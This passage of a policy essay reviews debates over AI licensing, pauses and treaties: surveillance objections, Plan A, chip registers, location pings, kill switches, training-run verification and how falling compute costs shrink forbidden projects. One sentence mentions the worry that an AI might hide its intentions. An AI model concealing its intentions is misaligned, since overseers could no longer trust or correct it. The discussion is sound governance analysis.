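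Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a different argument that is harder to answer. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they accepted that a government could watch data centres for large training runs. But they argued that because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, the government would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" to stop people from reaching it. Training an image classifier to the same standard, for example, became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best openly available language models of 2023, had cost less than $1 million to train.

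A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every fifteen months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight or nine years, and language models have probably been getting cheaper even faster. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would bring a delay of a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such models for anyone to police them.

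Yudkowsky had foreseen the problem, so he wanted the cap to keep falling. But a lower cap covers more machines and more owners. He and Soares later proposed outlawing research on efficiency. That ban would slow efficiency gains and so reduce the need to inspect small computers, but it would work by restricting what people may discover and publish, like the part of Joy's plan that came closest to censorship.

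In the United States, a law of that kind would face constitutional challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for AI models and the classification of AI research as secret, and concludes that the Constitution significantly limits what the government can do. Scher works at MIRI, so people close to the proposal are taking these limits seriously.

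Some people who feared surveillance still accepted certain controls. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers. It argues that the danger from controls rises with their severity, and warns that "drastic measures also risk doom". This position fits the evidence better than Howard's because it allows for a difference between a register of chip buyers and a search of every laptop.

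Reason, which had published Postrel's attack, did not repeat it against the 2023 letter. Its article *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) argued that waiting until everyone was confident of an AI system's effects would require nearly perfect foresight, and listed famous prophecies of doom that had failed. A six-month pause at a handful of laboratories may have been too limited to prompt the older charge. Max More also returned to the subject that year. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that More's article seemed to leave humanity only a choice between stopping advanced AI and hurrying to obtain its benefits.

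### World government

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked the international side of these plans in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He thought a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and probably wouldn't work, because no major power would give up a capability that its adversaries were pursuing openly or in secret. In 2000, More had said much the same about nanotechnology. Thierer accepted that treaties and sanctions could help against some malicious uses, but he preferred informal norms and constant communication between countries. He warned that reducing one existential risk can create another, including war.

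Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes make that warning hard to dismiss. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the plan in his article was unusual. One defender compared it to how governments already treat the spread of nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A critic replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so they were weak evidence about bombing a data centre in China. Another reader thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, as Yudkowsky seemed to be, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the chance below 20%.

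None of this amounts to world government. A group of powerful states that threatens outsiders is closer to the way the world already works, and Caplan's fear of a tyranny with no rivals would not apply unless those states merged. The arrangement might still be very dangerous, and a person could reasonably reject Yudkowsky's plan for risking nuclear war while believing that it would not invade most people's privacy.

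In June 2025 the investor Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that the usual answer to every existential risk is global governance, which for AI would mean a world government that controlled all the computers and logged "every single keystroke". That autumn he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who rules the world before it ends. According to recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, he argued that a 21st-century Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. In his view, a tyrant would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety.

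Thiel's argument descends from Trei's prediction that people who wanted control would make use of Joy's fears. It is a claim about what frightened people will accept, so it would apply whether or not the danger was real. Advocates of an AI treaty can fairly cite the history of nuclear weapons against it. Fear of nuclear war was intense in the 1950s and 1960s, and some serious people called for world government, but governments created the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which track uranium and do not monitor the public. A treaty on computers might turn out differently, since far more people use computers than enrich uranium. Thiel is chairman of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

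The American government has rejected global control of AI too, though mostly for other reasons. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* described how the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI in July 2025, and China published one that stressed international cooperation three days later. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A government that wants to dominate AI has good reason to refuse international control, whatever it thinks about privacy. The day before, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, so his administration had no general objection to international verification.

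### Licensed firms and captured regulators

Howard's deeper worry was that licensing would give a few companies full use of the most powerful models, while everyone else would get a restricted service such as a chatbot. If AI became powerful enough to justify the licences, he argued, those companies might become more powerful than any state. The board that granted the licences could become the most powerful group in the world.

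Kapoor and Narayanan worried about more ordinary harms. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be unable to find work anywhere. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they rejected nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They thought it would create single points of failure and make society less resilient, increasing the risks it was meant to reduce.

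Joy's critics had said little about this in 2000, when they mostly feared the state, or the outlaws who would ignore a ban. The charge came out of the licensing debate of 2023, and it applies much less to a halt. Yudkowsky's halt would stop OpenAI and the Pentagon along with everyone else. It might preserve the current ranking of companies, since they would keep the models they already had, but it would not give anyone a licence to build better ones.

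Two of Howard's claims are also in some tension. He maintained that models are just numbers, so easy to copy that nobody can control their spread, and also that licensing would leave them in very few hands. He reconciled the two by predicting that only companies rich enough to train models and criminals willing to steal them would have them. That could happen, but the more easily models leak, the harder it is for any company to keep a lasting monopoly.

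Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is a separate charge from concentration of power, which could happen even if every company opposed licensing. But in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that any licence inherently restricts competition. Kapoor and Narayanan added that companies that had won such a regime could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

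Nobody could have accused Joy of this, since he was asking his own industry to give up work it wanted to do. The charge concerns who gains from a rule, but a rule that benefits its supporters may still be a good one. A ban on dangerous cars, for example, would benefit companies that make safe ones. The stronger reply is to write rules that restrict the largest developers most, though a company that helps write the rules has a strong incentive to avoid that.

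### Plan A and the global panopticon

The surveillance charge became more prominent in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed proposal called *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It describes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who had worked on it, called it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wanted the extra decade partly to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

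Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Eventually either country could halt the other's data centres remotely. Companies would have to publish their research. From 2030 they could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

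Alexander reported that readers called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". The technology writer Ramez Naam made the charge more carefully, in remarks that the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Naam wrote that the proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He called the result "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he believed the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism.

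Alexander answered that governments regulate plenty of industries in this way without becoming tyrannies. He compared AI chips to Xanax, an anxiety drug whose factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. He argued that chips would be easier to control because fewer companies make them. He guessed that the plan would move the chip industry from about the middle of a ranking of American industries by how annoying their regulation is to the 95th percentile. He pointed out that in January the Trump administration had quietly required chipmakers to check their customers, and even their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone had warned of dictatorship. He conceded that banning new open-weight models was a real loss of freedom, but said it would not involve searching anyone's computer for old ones.

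This is a good answer to people who object to registering factories, but the comparison with Xanax is less reassuring than Alexander intended. As he mentions, pharmacies must enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can read, so the regime keeps records on ordinary people as well as companies.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, raises a form of the objection that Alexander's reply does not address. It concerns what passes through the chips after the factories have sold them. As the critique describes it, the plan would put nearly all AI use in data centres where governments could physically read it through taps on the cables. The plan assumes people will use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so access to AI conversations would be access to almost everything. The critique compares this to giving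 the government every file on your computer.

The plan does include "zero data retention", under which companies would not store what consumers type, but the critic thought this protected little. The full guarantee would cover computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s (a leading AI chip) worldwide. A partial guarantee would cover up to another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have none. If every category reached its limit, about one part in a million of the world's AI computing would be fully private. The critic also saw nothing to stop either government from dropping the guarantee. Each country could shut down the other's chips for breaking the main deal, but neither would lose anything by spying on its own citizens.

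One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI systems and the public would know less about them. He added that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private and open-weight models stayed legal. That is a large concession, since it makes the most intrusive parts optional. But another commenter thought that for any plan of this kind there is a similar one in which the governments carrying it out also take all the power, and that they would always prefer that one.

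Other readers doubted that the plan would make privacy much worse. The American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies, and the companies read some of them anyway. Alexander described how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user to the police. The company's leaders decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Those who sided with the critic answered that asking a company for records about a suspect is quite different from having a tap on the cable. They also compared open-weight models to strong encryption, which protects even non-users because the authorities can't treat every user as a suspect.

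The surveillance charge is most persuasive here. Counting chips under a treaty need not involve monitoring the public, just as IAEA inspections don't. But if governments routinely read what people ask their AI systems, that would be mass surveillance, whatever the purpose. The plan is meant to avoid this, but it would create the access first and rely on governments not to use it.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the dispute was really about how fast AI would improve. He wrote that he would join the plan's detractors if AI remains a normal technology, but would be closer to its supporters if superintelligence is coming by 2030, because every other option would then be even more naive. He did not know which was true, so he suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make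 everyone more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have often ignored such red lines.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

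In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The leading laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

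David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). It makes sense that he chose this charge over the surveillance objection, which has little force here because evaluators inside a few laboratories would observe the staff and their experiments and have no reason to look at anyone else's computer.

Sacks has a point about motives, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new company can. Self-interest explains the waiting period less well, because it would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, and in November 2026 that was quite likely to be Anthropic.

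## What a limit on AI training would have to monitor

Amodei's outside evaluators would work in known laboratories. A treaty limiting AI training would also have to deal with undeclared projects, and most proposed treaties rely on tracking chips to find them. How much surveillance this would take depends largely on how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

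An AI model consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change the weights so that the model does slightly better, make the change and repeat, often for months. Thousands of chips may share this work, which requires them to exchange results constantly. Ordinary internet connections make this exchange much slower, so developers usually put the chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables. They also buy specialised chips, because gaming graphics cards exchange data much more slowly.

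The usual unit of measurement is the H100, a chip launched in 2022 by Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. On paper an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum, is a reasonable figure. The number of chips a training run needs is

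total operations / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A Californian law of 2025 used 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, to pick out the leading developers. A run of that size lasting 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, needs

10^26 / (4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. They would use about 32 megawatts, as much electricity as 25,000 American homes.

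Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China has a growing chip industry, but nobody could build a rival to this supply chain in secret.

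Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because governments can detect large amounts of it, keep it from particular users and count it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues also wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

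### How low the limit is

In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published the draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had called for. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its 2024 model V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

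Other proposals set very different limits, and the table applies the same arithmetic to them.

| Training limit | Who uses it | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban | 320 | 0.3 MW | Slight |
| 10^25 | A 2025 proposal for a "pause button" | 3,200 | 3 MW | Uncertain |
| 10^26 | California, to identify leading developers | 32,000 | 32 MW | Usually visible to satellites |
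| 10^27 | Two other 2025 proposals for a ban | 320,000 | 320 MW | Very hard to hide |

Inspectors enforcing a ban on training above 10^27 operations would be looking for some of the largest buildings in the world, while those enforcing MIRI's ban would have to find forty servers with eight chips each, which would cost about $10 million. The lower limit makes the treaty much harder to police. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher and colleagues preferred a low limit, partly because they expect models to become more capable for the same amount of computing.

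Even so, 320 H100s are too many for the garages and bathrooms that worried Postrel. A large American house can draw about 48 kilowatts of electricity. If the owner used all of it to run 48 chips, they would take about 20 months to perform 10^24 operations.

The 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would perform about 2×10^23 operations in a year. At that rate, they would take five years to reach the limit on training new models. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume slightly better use of the chips and a less precise number format, which H100s process twice as fast. The limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 operations. The 16 chips could break it in six months at the slower rate, or in 73 days under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. This is a gap in the draft, although they acknowledge that the allowance might have to fall to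 eight chips.

### Factories, owners and registers

A complete monitoring scheme would have several layers, which differ a lot in whom they affect and how close they are to working.

| Layer | What the monitors learn | About whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and registers | How many chips exist and who owns them | Chipmakers and owners of large clusters | American export licences and customer checks; no international register |
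| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Data-centre operators | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether they are running | Operators and their staff | Possible now; some checks by Nvidia, none under a treaty |
| Evidence of training | The size of a run, and sometimes its data and methods | AI developers | Small experiments and designs |
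| Cloud reports | Who rents a lot of computing power | Large customers | Partly in force through export rules |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Projects that nobody declared | Potentially anyone | Existing national laws and spy agencies; no treaty |

The first layer of monitoring resembles the record-keeping used for nuclear material. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to find its large groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Monitors would also track every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

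Big data centres could stay where they are and keep their current owners. A small company or university might have to move its chips into someone else's building and use them remotely. This would be a real imposition, but mainly on property rights, since many organisations already rent computing power and use it remotely.

Hardly any private individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But the allowance measures computing power, so it covers fewer chips as they improve. A single server with eight of Nvidia's next-generation B200 chips already exceeds it. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor smaller sales, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster a few chips at a time. Scher and colleagues considered requiring anyone who bought even one such chip to register, but left this out.

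The register would have to begin with the chips already sold. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think other records could account for much of the rest, but would leave something like a million chips with no known owner, enough for about 3,000 clusters of 320 chips. Governments should do considerably better, because they can demand sales records that Epoch AI never saw. If they also tracked all new chips, they would need to search for the old ones only once.

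### Checking where a chip is

A register soon goes out of date if owners can move chips without telling anyone. The best-developed remedy is to estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal go faster. With enough servers, this method can often show which country a chip is in, but not what the chip is calculating.

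CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the most practical way to track chips is a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The system would make smuggling more expensive, and the study calls the system's own cost "feasible but non-trivial". But the study also finds significant shortcomings that it says people have neglected. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

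For now, Nvidia itself runs the main working example of chip tracking. It announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers install a small program that reports on the health, integrity and number of their chips, and Nvidia combines these reports with the delay in communications to estimate where the chips are. The tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use it. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), or about 0.5% of the number Epoch AI counted. The US Commerce Department can use the results in its audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

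### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia had sounded much less willing a year earlier. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. On 31 July China's internet regulator, citing American calls for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders locate it or shut it down.

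A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have any. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit such controls, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The comparison is good, given how quickly Blaze found a way around Clipper.

Reber's argument is strong against kill switches. MIRI's draft would allow "remote deactivation capabilities", which would let its executive council, at first just the United States and China, disable chips if it could not verify their owners' compliance. Anyone who stole that power could shut down much of a country's AI. His argument is far weaker against a location check that the buyer knows about, because the check reveals only where a machine is and gives no control over it. Nvidia's later behaviour suggests that the company also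 sees this difference.

The industry's technical objections also look weaker than they did. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not confirm this. The bill as drafted would accept inspections, statements from companies or pings.

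Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. In November it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. The most important of the three would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

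China's objection is harder to answer, because a buyer cannot easily check what a foreign company has put in a chip. An American law requiring location checks would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Chinese chips, which American companies and officials can't track. Unlike American export controls, a treaty that China had joined could cover factories in both countries.

### Smuggled servers and rented ones

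The best evidence of how badly the present system fails to stop chip smuggling comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He told Scott's committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he added that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

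Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but that he had not believed it was sending chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about this, which he denied. Whoever was right, a company that inspects a large customer closely risks losing sales, which supports CSET's case for giving the job to somebody else.

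Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The number matters more for MIRI's treaty, which forty uninspected boxes could defeat, than for export controls, which can succeed by keeping most chips out of China. But a treaty would give monitors more help. An inspector with a right of entry could insist on opening the boxes, whereas Nvidia could only stop selling. China would also have to look for smuggled chips instead of benefiting from them. The leaks Huang described were in warehouses and data centres, and watching ordinary people would have done very little to stop them.

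Customers who rent chips remotely don't need to smuggle them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Scott referring to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would all be where they were supposed to be. To detect it, somebody has to know who is renting the chips.

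Cloud companies already know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can report the names of customers who rent enough for a large training run without reading anyone's files. The American government has begun to regulate such rentals, and Nvidia says it will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The European Union also requires developers to notify regulators of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though this relies on developers to report themselves.

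### Inside the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Inspection is the least experimental part of the scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of the methods, rates it "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that occasional visits cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Monitoring under MIRI's draft would start with inspectors who have constant access to the chips, helped by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors, and with slaughterhouses, which may not operate without an inspector present. The people observed would mostly be technicians at work.

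Some of these measurements can distinguish training from ordinary use without anyone reading the data, because chips exchange far more information during large-scale training than when they run a finished model. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between groups of chips with slower ones. The chips could then still run a finished model for users, but could not efficiently train a large one. If the inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

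Sovereignty is a bigger obstacle than personal privacy. Every run above 10^22 operations would need in-person, written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. By the earlier arithmetic, 16 H100s do that much work in 18 days, so a university in Ohio might need a Chinese official's signature for a modest experiment. The draft lets military and intelligence data centres have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks. Governments would insist on this, but it would weaken inspection in the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

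### Proving what a run did without showing the code

An AI company's code, data and weights may be worth billions of dollars, and the company will not want a rival's government to see them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let inspectors check a training run without learning the company's secrets.

The idea of doing this for large training runs goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. His scheme has four steps:

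1. From time to time, each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and records a "hash" of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes, but from which nobody can work out the weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each hash to a transcript.
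4. The two sides rerun parts of the training, under conditions that keep the data secret, to check that the transcript really produces those weights.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and used 320 of them for a forbidden run. If the snapshots are intact, inspectors who check about 930 chips at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 320. The company would then have a hash that it could not match to any permitted run.

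Shavit presented this as a set of research problems, and researchers have solved only some of them. Later in 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested one part on small language models. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, so a checker can use its predictions to test whether the developer has told the truth about the data. Their methods caught all the known ways of faking a training transcript. This is encouraging, but the models were thousands of times smaller than those a treaty would cover.

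The rerun in the fourth step is difficult because the developer fears that the inspectors' computers will copy its data, and the inspectors fear that the developer's computers will give false answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that passes between a whole cluster and the outside world, using equipment that does not depend on a processor both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster. They would still need other methods to check that the owner's account was correct and that the work was allowed.

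In principle, cryptography could make the rerun unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, and in 2023 Shavit considered this unworkable for the largest models. His scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack, and Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification but warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

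Even a perfect proof would apply only to chips the inspectors knew about. It would also come too late if a developer had already finished a dangerous model, because anyone can copy the weights without leaving a trace.

MIRI's draft protects developers' secrets much less than Shavit's scheme does. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. The draft requires this because it restricts training methods as well as the size of a run, and inspectors could not easily check a method without seeing it. The data may include medical records or other personal information, so this is one of the few points where people with no connection to AI development would be exposed. The staff could not take data out of the building, and the system would log their access.

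### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of a treaty most likely to fail. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 MW and needs a cooling plant that looks oddly large on a fairly small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Someone trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 chips or more.

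Electricity records have the same weakness. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, so officials could visit them all. But a cluster of 320 chips uses only about 0.3 MW, and millions of American businesses use electricity on a similar scale. Searching their records would cover many companies that have nothing to do with AI, though it would still not be surveillance of people's homes.

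To find small clusters, governments would depend more on people reporting them. Somebody has to buy the servers, install them and pay for the electricity, and a treaty could protect and reward anyone who reported a violation. This is more promising than Joy's reliance on whistleblowers, because even a small cluster is hard to set up alone, although smaller projects employ fewer people who might report them.

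Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for policing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Five would protect whistleblowers. Only two include searches of financial records, two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and two include signals intelligence, which covers intercepting communications. They don't count MIRI's draft treaty among the proposals that use signals intelligence, but the treaty lists "cyber" and "signals" among the means countries may use for verification.

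Intelligence gathering is the part of the scheme that could most easily extend to the public, because an agency looking for a secret project does not know in advance whose messages to read. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of their treaty for authoritarian ends. They propose narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, and argue that without a treaty, a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. They also cite as a precedent the extensive surveillance the American government already conducts, including of Americans, though Joy's critics would have found that alarming.

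## Whether narrow monitoring would stay narrow

A treaty that monitored only large groups of chips might work well in its first year but later have to cover smaller groups, because training an AI system of any given ability takes less computing every year. Kapoor and Narayanan used this point in 2023 to argue that licensing would need ever harsher surveillance. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, took the argument further that year in his essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, arguing that a pause lasting decades would probably require a worldwide police state.

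### Matthew Barnett's argument

He thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that governments would adopt open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. These might begin as a shorter pause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended its older reactors for three months, and the suspension turned into a plan to close them all. He expected governments to extend an AI pause too, because people worry that an AI might hide its intentions, and he knew of no way to prove that a new system was not doing so.

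A long pause would also have to hold everywhere. A country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one than it would from breaking a pause, so he thought a lasting pause would probably need a world government.

Finally, he reasoned from one estimate of how much computing the human brain does that 10^24 operations might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023, and MIRI later set its ban at that level. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised hardware prices by 1,000% might lose its effect within a decade. Better methods were cutting costs even faster. In image recognition, they had halved the computing needed for a given result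 about every nine months. Much of this progress came from small experiments and papers anyone could read, so stopping it would mean policing what researchers tell each other.

Matthew Barnett admitted that his conclusion was uncertain, and he did not accuse campaigners of wanting a police state. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was.

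In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so calling for a pause adds little to the risk. The American retreat on encryption supports him, although the long war on drugs shows that governments do not always retreat. Matthew Barnett answered that his own argument still counts against an indefinite pause, because such a pause would be either unworkable or oppressive. But even a pause that governments abandon after ten years provides ten years of delay, which may be most of what its supporters wanted.

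### How quickly a forbidden project shrinks

Estimates of how quickly computing needs fall vary widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of roughly two- to sixfold. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. He coauthored MIRI's draft treaty and is a different person from Matthew Barnett.

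If a project needs N chips today and governments leave groups of up to n chips unmonitored, the project will escape monitoring after

years = log(N / n) / log(yearly fall)

A project that uses 30,000 H100s for 90 days is about the size California uses to identify leading developers. The table shows how many chips the same project would need later, and when it would fit on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

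| Yearly fall | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8,900 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 19 |
| 2-fold | 3,750 | 940 | 120 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 120 | 5 | 7 |
| 6-fold | 140 | 4 | Less than 1 | 4 |

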